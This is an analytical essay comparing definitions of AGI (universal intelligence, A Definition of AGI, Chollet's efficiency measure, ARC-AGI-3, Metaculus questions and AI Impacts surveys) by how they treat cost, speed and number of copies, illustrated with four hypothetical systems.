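Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, with its instructions and built-in tools, instead of just the model. Developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would not show how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues also note that some systems may be able to call other AI systems.

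This makes it harder to count copies. Suppose a model writes an expert-quality report in 1 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the system can recognise a good one, the chance of getting at least one good report from n attempts is

1 − 0.99^n.

With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 percent. A tester would record the result as the work of one system, but the operator would be running and paying for 300 sessions of the model. Chips that could run a million sessions could run only about 3,300 of these systems at once. In general, a fleet with room for N sessions can run N / k systems that each need k sessions at the same time.

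An estimate of how many workers a fleet could replace, C / r, must use the whole system's computing power as r. If a forecaster takes the quality score from a system that runs k sessions but takes r from a single session, the estimate will be k times too high. Costly could be such a system, in which case each professional's worth of work would occupy thousands of sessions.

The comparison with people also becomes less clear, because the profile ranks the whole system against individuals. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that crediting a model with what its tools can do is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They suggest that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools as the AI. But if those tools include other AI systems, a person could hand the whole task to one of them, and the baseline would no longer measure human ability.

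### Universal intelligence

The idea of leaving resources out is older than either paper. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an author of both, had defended it with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected expert definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula,

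Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule. The rule takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
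- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is therefore its average success across all these environments, weighted towards simple ones. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns reward in only one environment, which is fairly complex. A basic program that learns which actions bring rewards scores higher because it does tolerably well in many environments.

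No term in the formula for Υ depends on how much computation the agent uses. π describes which actions the agent takes, not how it finds them. Two machines that always choose the same actions therefore have the same π and the same Υ, even if one answers in a second and the other takes a year and uses far more energy. Time is counted only in turns, and the environment waits as long as necessary for the agent's next action. K(μ) measures the length of the environment's description, so it doesn't account for computation either. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that includes running time, but this would be the running time of the environment's program, not the agent's.

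Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. It considers every possible environment and future before each action.

Legg and Hutter argued that including a resource limit in the definition of intelligence would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works under them, so the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they were not short of resources. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. They accepted that even an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it performed well. They treated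 efficiency, meaning the most intelligence per unit of computing, as a separate goal.

The formula does reward learning in fewer turns, because an agent that is slow to learn how an environment works misses rewards along the way. François Chollet, an AI researcher, treats efficiency in learning new skills as central to intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula penalizes inefficient learning only when it happens in the environment, where a thousand attempts can use up most of the available reward. The same number of attempts made inside the machine between two turns doesn't lower the score.

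### Wang's objection

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defined intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains insufficiency as three conditions: a system has finite memory and processing time, it must be open to tasks its builders did not specify, and it must work in real time.

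Legg and Hutter had cited an earlier version of this definition, and Wang replied to them in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He conceded that every theory simplifies, but argued that a theory is no longer very relevant to its subject if it removes a defining feature, and he regarded limited resources as a defining feature of intelligence. He also denied that a limited system necessarily comes to resemble an unlimited one as it gets more computing power, so AIXI may be a poor guide to real machines. When a system has a known method for a problem and enough resources to carry it out, Wang called the work computation and saw no need to call it intelligence.

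Wang's condition concerns how a system handles a deadline, and sets no minimum speed. His example is a program that takes three seconds to solve a problem. It gives no answer if the user stops it after two seconds, and waiting another four doesn't improve the result. An "anytime" program produces a rough answer early and improves it for as long as the user lets it run.

Slow could work either way. One design might produce nothing for 50 hours and then deliver work that would take a professional an hour. Another might give a rough answer after ten minutes and keep improving it until it reached the same quality after 50 hours. The two designs have the same cost, speed and number of copies, but only the second fits Wang's idea of working in real time.

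Under Legg and Hutter's formula, Slow scores as well as the professional it equals if the environment waits for each action, but real environments often don't. If each turn lasted one second and the environment moved on regardless, Slow would send an empty action on most turns, which would make it a different π with a lower score. The formula does not fix the length of a turn, so whoever applies it decides whether speed counts. Wang made the general point that applying a formal definition still requires interpretation.

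The argument that resource limits are superfluous because every machine has them is weaker than it looks, since it doesn't distinguish Slow from Abundant. Both have finite resources, but one is a thousand times as fast as the other. Ordinary usage also gives speed some weight. Legg and Hutter themselves quote a statement signed by 52 experts that includes the ability to "learn quickly", and they mention that the psychologist Louis Thurstone counted perceptual speed among seven primary mental abilities. Their rat example, however, is a good argument against including cost. A person who needs an expensive education to become a good lawyer is no less intelligent for it, and the same seems true of Costly.

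Wang's definition has the opposite weakness. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that his "adaptation" refers more to effort than to outcome, so a system can make the best of what it has and still fail. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, proposed giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which is closer to how people judge animals and human experts. A milestone definition needs to give success some role, because a system can adapt well to its limits and still be unable to do the work.

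### Verdicts on the four test systems

The verdicts below assume that the $50-an-hour professional is typical of skilled adults, which puts all four systems at about the 50th percentile.

| | Costly | Slow | Scarce | Abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, no time limit | Competent AGI | Competent AGI | Competent AGI | Competent AGI |
| Levels of AGI, same time limit as people | Competent AGI | Below Competent | Competent AGI | Competent AGI or higher |
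| 2026 cognitive profile, untimed tests | At or above the median | At or above the median | At or above the median | At or above the median |
| 2026 response speed, outside the profile | Human speed | 50 times slower | Human speed | 20 times faster |
| Universal intelligence, environment waits | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |

*Levels of AGI* sets no requirement for cost or number of copies. It implies a minimum speed only if enough of the tasks in the eventual benchmark are urgent or live. With a pass mark of 90 percent, for example, Slow would fail if it couldn't meet the deadlines on more than a tenth of the tasks.

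The 2026 framework also does not specify cost or number of copies. It would measure Slow's delays separately, but Burnell and colleagues do not say how slow a system can be before a good profile stops counting. Scarce and Abundant would have similar profiles on untimed tests, although Scarce can replace a hundred professionals and Abundant can replace 20 million.

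## Definitions that score speed or learning efficiency

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and it includes speed in its score. Google DeepMind instead measures response speed separately from its ten faculties.

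Hendrycks and his co-authors measure AGI using ten broad abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together, and nearly all major IQ tests now draw on it. The ten abilities are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, working memory, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing, storing long-term memories and retrieving them. Each is worth 10 percent of the total score, and a system must score 100 percent to qualify as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

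### Ten tests of speed

The speed score is the sum of the scores on ten tests worth 1 percent each. A system earns the 1 percent if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and nothing if it is slower. Any time the system spends "thinking" before it answers counts against it.

| Test | Example | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | Fail |
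| Perceptual comparison | Find the mismatched names in two lists | Fail |
| Reading | Read a passage for 60 seconds, then answer a question about it | Pass |
| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | Pass |
| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | Pass |
| Simple reaction | Respond whenever a video shows a blue flash | Fail |
| Choice reaction | Give the direction of an arrow | Fail |
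| Inspection | Pick the image that contains a bell | Fail |
| Comparison | Decide which of two words has more vowels | Fail |
| Pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible in 30 seconds with a virtual mouse | Fail |

Both models therefore scored 3 percent. GPT-4 could not handle images or sound at all, and GPT-5 handled them too slowly.

Under *A Definition of AGI*, a system that scores zero for speed and full marks for everything else gets 90 percent, so it is not AGI. Costing $5,000 an hour would not lower a system's score, because none of the tests limits spending. The paper considers price only in its definition of a separate term, "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people. Those tasks include physical work, so none of the four test systems would qualify.

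A slow system can lose more than the ten points for speed, because some of the other abilities also include timed tests. Six points of memory retrieval depend on fluency, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. One point of auditory processing depends on holding a conversation without long delays. A system 50 times slower than a person at everything would lose all 17 points and score 83 percent.

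But Slow might be slow only when it reasons at length, in which case it could still copy a passage much faster than a person can. If it could also skip the long reasoning on easy questions, it might pass every speed test, score 100 percent and still need nearly twelve weeks for a week's work. The definition's minimum speed for simple tasks does not guarantee a useful speed on long ones.

### Other ways to weight and average the scores

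Equal weights imply that a system with no speed is as close to AGI as one with no long-term memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, whereas a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds proposed the weights

w = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s,

where g is how closely an ability tracks general intelligence in people, s is how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. Both g and s add up to 1 across the ten abilities.

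In Reynolds's illustrative weights, reasoning counts for 14 percent and speed for 6, so the system with no speed would score 94 percent. Long-term memory storage counts for only 7 percent, so a system with no lasting memory would score 93 percent. That is higher than its score under equal weights, which Reynolds criticised as too generous to such systems. GPT-5, which scored zero on memory storage, would rise from 57 to about 64 percent. Reynolds relies on separate tests, repeated after delays, to detect missing memory.

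Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the weights equal but changed the average. In an ordinary average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati used the generalised mean instead,

score = ((a₁^p + a₂^p + … + a₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where a₁ to a₁₀ are the ability scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest abilities more influence: as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's combined score averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. To avoid dividing by zero, Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth.

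Here is how each rule would score a system that is perfect at everything except speed, in percent:

| Scoring rule | Passes no speed tests | Passes one | Passes three, like GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90 | 91 | 93 |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Geometric mean | 25 | 79 | 89 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 53 | 81 |
| Fourati's combined score | 38 | 77 | 88 |

Fourati's approach is more persuasive for memory than for speed. Under the geometric mean, a system's score could jump from 25 to 79 percent because it learned to multiply 9 × 10 × 11 quickly enough, and such a large jump is hard to justify. The 25 percent is also partly arbitrary, since replacing zero with a thousandth instead of a millionth would make it 50 percent.

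None of these rules changes which systems count as AGI. As long as AGI requires a perfect score and speed has some weight, a system that fails even one speed test does not qualify. The rules matter more for tracking progress, because the same system could appear close to AGI under one rule and far from it under another. Cost is not one of the ten scores, so changing the weights or the type of average cannot make it count.

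### Chollet's definition: efficiency in learning

The speed tests time a system on things it can already do. François Chollet's definition concerns how much a system needs before it can do something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising to the task. In simplified form, the score for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

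generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. If two systems know equally little about a new game and both eventually play it well, but one needed 50 rounds and the other 5,000, the first is more intelligent under this definition. A program that starts with a complete table of winning moves gets almost no credit, because all its skill is prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, accepted that a large enough table of answers would be intelligent.

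The ratio doesn't include money or time, so the system that learned in 50 rounds could spend a month and $1 million on computing between one round and the next without changing its score.

Chollet also devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the ARC Prize foundation now runs. The foundation defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is less precise than Chollet's ratio because "efficiently" could refer to experience, money or time. The word "outperform" in OpenAI's charter is similarly ambiguous.

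### Cost per puzzle

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule behind a few example transformations and apply it to a new grid. For the second version, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

ARC Prize reports each system's cost alongside its score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls the relationship "a key measure of efficiency". Cost does not reduce the score, so two systems that solve the same puzzles get the same score even if one costs a thousand times as much to run.

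### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and how to win.

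The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level with no more actions than the baseline. According to ARC Prize, cost measures how much computing a system used, while the number of actions measures how much experience it needed. Counting actions therefore measures the experience part of Chollet's definition.

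The games are turn-based, so a system can take as long as it likes over each action and use that time to practise outside the game. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. A model could try thousands of moves in the program, and only its moves in the real game would count.

Running extra copies can also leave experience out of the reported count. When a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with another model and kept the better result, without counting the actions in the discarded run. An operator could also have a hundred copies of one model each play a game from scratch and report only the best run. The reported action count would look like a human's, even though the whole system had used a hundred times as much experience. To apply Chollet's definition, a tester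 has to decide whether the learner is one copy or the whole group.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and software condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for the adapted setup in July, when the company's best model had a verified score of 7.78 percent.

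In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, costing $26,098, and 99.9 percent in the adapted setup, costing $18,817. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one in November. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists it at 100 percent.

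The comparison is very different in dollars, with GPT-6 Astra's adapted run costing about 27 times as much per game as a person, excluding bonuses. The run cost about $342 per game, based on the 55 games that ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports for this part of the test. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. At the human pace of ten minutes per game, Astra cost roughly $2,050 per human-equivalent hour, within a factor of three of the hourly cost of the imagined system Costly.

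ARC Prize pointed out that the fee mostly pays for a person's time. Electricity equal to the energy a brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents per game, which makes Astra roughly 500,000 times as expensive. The comparison with wages is more relevant to an employer. The comparison with brain energy is less fair, because Astra's price covers chips and profit as well as electricity. A definition that required AI to be as cheap as a human would have to specify which human cost to use.

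In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $49,791 and 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off. Reasoning probably lowered the cost by helping the model work out each game and waste fewer moves. The adapted setup was also about 3.7 times faster than the standard one on games that Astra solved in both. The same weights can therefore look cheaper, faster and more capable just because the operator lets the model keep its reasoning.

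ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Costly, Slow, Scarce and Abundant

The table assumes that all four systems get full marks on every untimed test and learn new games in as many actions as a typical person. A person needs about ten minutes for each game.

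| | Costly | Slow | Scarce | Abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI*, if Slow is slow at everything | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| *A Definition of AGI*, if Slow is quick at simple tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Score on ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time per game | 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Cost per game | $833 | $0.83 | $0.83 | $0.83 |

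Chollet's ratio does not include cost, speed or number of copies, so it treats the four systems alike if they have the same prior knowledge. ARC Prize's wording could exclude Costly if "efficiently" covers money, or Slow if it covers time. Abundant gets no extra credit for being 20 times as fast as a person, because *A Definition of AGI* does not reward speed beyond the human level and ARC-AGI-3 does not score speed.

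A tester's budget can still act as a hidden cost condition. ARC Prize once limited testing costs to $10,000, which would pay for only 12 of Costly's 55 games. All 55 would cost about $46,000, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's run without reasoning. Neither definition requires more than one copy, and Scarce could play all 55 games at once using 55 of its 100 copies.

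## Forecasting questions and expert surveys

Forecasting questions tend to define AGI in more detail than company charters do, because forecasters need an event with an identifiable date. Two widely quoted sets of dates come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, and AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In March 2026, the Metaculus forecast was 2032. AI Impacts' latest published survey gives either 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording of the question. The Metaculus and survey dates are for different events, since a system as expensive as Costly could bring about the Metaculus event without bringing about either of the survey's.

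### The Metaculus criteria

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) requires a single "unified" system to pass four tests: a conversation, a model-building task, an exam and a set of programming problems.

The conversation is a two-hour Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with people, as they would in an ordinary messaging app, and try to work out which participant is the machine. They are told to ask difficult questions that favour humans. The criteria don't set a reply time, but the system has to reply fast enough to hold a conversation. Slow needs 25 minutes for a reply that takes a person 30 seconds, so it could send only about four replies in the test. The minimum speed is vague because people also leave gaps when they text, and a system working at half human speed might go unnoticed. Abundant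 can delay its replies to match a person's pace.

A version of Slow that is quick at simple tasks would have a better chance. It could chat normally, but a puzzle that takes a person two minutes would take it 100 minutes. It could say it didn't know the answer, as people often do, but it probably couldn't do so every time.

The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. One copy can provide it, and two hours of Costly's work would cost $10,000. The administrators may also accept a "sufficiently similar" test, and even Slow could pass if they accepted a conversation by letter over several weeks.

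For the model-building task, the system has to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. There is no time limit, and the parts stay where they are while the system thinks. If a hobbyist needs 30 hours, Costly would do the job for $150,000, not counting the robot, and Slow would take about nine weeks. One success is again enough, no matter how many attempts fail first.

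The exam is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. The system must average at least 90 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from March 2026. If a person needs a minute for each of the roughly 14,000 test questions, Costly would cost $1.2 million to run on the exam. A single copy of Slow would need 16 months, which the criteria allow.

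An older wording of the question also required at least 75 percent in every subject. A copy of the question on the prediction site Manifold, under the same title, still has that wording. Without the 75 percent minimum, a system could score zero in one subject and still pass by averaging 91.6 percent in the other 56. People who forecast under the older wording were therefore predicting a slightly harder event.

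### Top-1 accuracy and hidden attempts

The programming problems come from APPS, another benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. In Manifold's copy, the system needs a "top-1 strict accuracy" of at least 90 percent on the interview-level problems. A problem counts as solved only if the one program the system submits passes every test. Metaculus contrasts this with top-k accuracy, in which a system produces k programs and only the best one counts. If each attempt independently has a 40 percent chance of working, the system would score about 92 percent under top-5 accuracy, enough to reach the threshold, but only 40 percent under top-1.

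The rule does not clearly prevent a system from making many attempts internally. Costly could write a thousand programs, run them on the examples given in the problem, and submit the most promising one, so a tester would see only one answer. This is also fairer than top-k, which uses the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the winner, giving the system information that a job candidate would not have. On this reading, top-1 accuracy requires the system to choose its own answer but does not limit how much computing it uses.

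The criteria could also be read more strictly. The wording describes top-k as choosing among outputs "from the model", and Costly's thousand drafts are outputs from a model. On this reading, Costly would have to rely on a single draft and might fail. I expect most testers would judge the system by what it submits, but the criteria allow either reading.

The "unified" clause requires enough integration that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the car. It is meant to exclude a bundle of programs that each specialise in one of the tests. It doesn't exclude a thousand sessions of the same model, because they are not specialised, and it doesn't require a second copy. It also sets no deadline for the explanation.

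APPS has 3,000 interview-level test problems. If each takes a professional half an hour, running Costly on all of them would cost $7.5 million, which brings the total for all four tests to about $9 million. A large AI company could pay that just for the publicity.

Manifold's copy of the question is settled by whichever of these comes first: a demonstration of everything the question requires, a credible statement by the developers that an existing system can do it, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. A system that would need $9 billion to complete the tests could therefore qualify without completing them, if its developers credibly stated that it could. The criteria don't specify cost or number of copies, and only the conversation implies a speed.

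### The weaker question and the forecasts

Metaculus has an easier version of the question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It replaces the robot with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and requires the system to pass a simpler Turing test and a test of common-sense reading, and to score well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam. As in the harder question, the conversation in the Turing test implies a speed, but cost and number of copies are unspecified.

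The system may use at most 100 hours of play to learn the game. This limits its experience rather than its speed, much like the action count in ARC-AGI-3, because the hours are game time and a tester can pause the game while Slow decides what to do.

| Date of forecast | Median for the weaker question | Median for the general question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| August 2025 | — | July 2032 |
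| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | — | September 2032 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the median forecast for the general question moved about seven years earlier, while the median for the weaker question hardly moved. Forecasters remained very uncertain. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance that the general system would arrive before the end of November 2027 and a 25 percent chance that it would arrive after 2041.

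Forecasts for nearly the same criteria can also differ by 20 years depending on who makes them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. One question combined the two-hour Turing test, the exam and the programming problems with Montezuma's Revenge. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. At the end of the tournament, the Metaculus median was 2040, even though its criteria also included the model car.

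### What AI Impacts asked researchers

AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

The survey had two definitions of human-level AI. It randomly assigned some respondents to one and some to the other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the exact wording:

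- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor exists when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers".

Both questions included instructions to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

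Both definitions require the machine to be cheaper than the worker, and "unaided" means it can't rely on a person to check its results, which was the largest expense in OpenAI's GDPval study. This cost condition is stricter than the one in Holden Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which allows costs in the same range as human wages. It may also be stricter than it looks, because the survey doesn't specify whose wages to use. Slow, Scarce and Abundant all cost $5 an hour, which is less than a professional earning $50 but more than a farm worker earning $2.

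Neither definition states a speed, but "every task" includes interpreting a live conversation and operating on an emergency patient, which a system as slow as Slow could not do. "Any occupation" also rules out such a system. Neither definition specifies a number of copies. A hundred machines would be enough to show that machines can do every job, because respondents were supposed to ignore whether anyone adopts them.

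The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this a very high bar and noted that it covers all tasks, including physical ones. Summaries tend to drop the price condition, which lowers the bar. The abstract by Grace and colleagues describes high-level machine intelligence as machines "outperforming humans in every possible task", without mentioning cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, shortens the definition in the same way. A reader of either summary could reasonably conclude that a machine costing $5,000 an hour would qualify.

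### The 69-year gap

The table shows when respondents in each survey expected a 50 percent chance of each milestone.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. But respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037, a gap of only ten years.

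The wording about cost can't explain the gap, because both definitions contain the same phrase about doing the work more cheaply. Differences between the respondents probably don't explain it either. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that random assignment makes the people who see each question an unbiased sample of all respondents.

Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but this contradicts the survey's instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. A deployment requirement would explain a long delay, since companies and hospitals take decades to change how they work. If anything, the survey's wording makes full automation slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that such machines "could be built".

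Respondents may have misread the questions partly because the two terms suggest different numbers of machines, though neither definition mentions a number. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy run by machines, so some respondents may have imagined millions of copies. "High-level machine intelligence" sounds like one clever machine, so they may have imagined a single copy. They may also have pictured different costs, such as the price of a robot surgeon when thinking about jobs and the price of software when thinking about tasks. This is speculation, because the survey didn't ask what people had in mind.

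Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they point to two differences in how the survey presented the questions. One is that only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. A respondent who feared a war or an economic collapse could therefore give a later date for full automation. Such fears would have to be common and strong to account for most of the gap.

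The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a late date for automating all occupations. People who saw the other question also needed to consider the hardest task, but nobody prompted them to name one.

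Another survey result favours 2047, although one could conclude that 2116 is the more considered answer. Researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come during their careers. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 for full automation.

The format of the question also greatly affects the answers. Some respondents estimated the year for a given probability, and others estimated the probability for a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Any single median from the survey hides this difference, which comes only from the wording of the question.

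These results are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog had no post about them as of May 2026. A repeat of the survey would probably produce earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its speed, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

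### A survey with a price cap

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports forecasts from April and May 2026 and uses a looser price condition. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as "equivalent human labor". It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

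For a professional earning $50 an hour, the cap is $250. Costly costs 20 times that. A system that costs $100 an hour would meet the cap but would be too expensive for either of the AI Impacts definitions. The definition implicitly requires a minimum speed because it covers every non-physical occupation, including live interpreting, and Slow could do hardly any of a live interpreter's work. It doesn't specify the number of copies. Scarce would be commercially available if its owner sold access to its hundred copies, even if most customers found them fully booked.

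The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. Those years are easy to misread as ordinary medians. Treating the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

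0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall median falls between those years.

The same article is also inconsistent about the price condition. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description omits the price cap and changes the standard from the 90th percentile to the best humans. Anyone who quoted only the footnote would attach the panel's dates to a different milestone.

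The panel may also be too cautious. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Two dates for two events

As originally described, none of the four test systems meets either AI Impacts definition, because they do only cognitive work and are no better than professionals at it. Three of them, Costly, Scarce and Abundant, could still meet the Metaculus criteria if they can also control a robot well enough to build the car and if Costly is allowed to choose among its own drafts.

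To isolate the effect of cost and speed, suppose all four systems could also do physical work and did everything better than the best human workers, at the same prices as before. For the AI Impacts definitions, suppose also that the relevant wage is $50 an hour.

| Definition | Costly | Slow | Scarce | Abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus general question | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
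| Full automation of labor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the example systems, the Metaculus and AI Impacts definitions now differ only on Costly, which meets the Metaculus definition but is too expensive to meet the AI Impacts one. If developers first reach this level of capability with a system that costs $5,000 an hour, and then need ten years to bring the price below $50 an hour, the Metaculus date will come ten years before the AI Impacts dates, even if both forecasts are exactly right.

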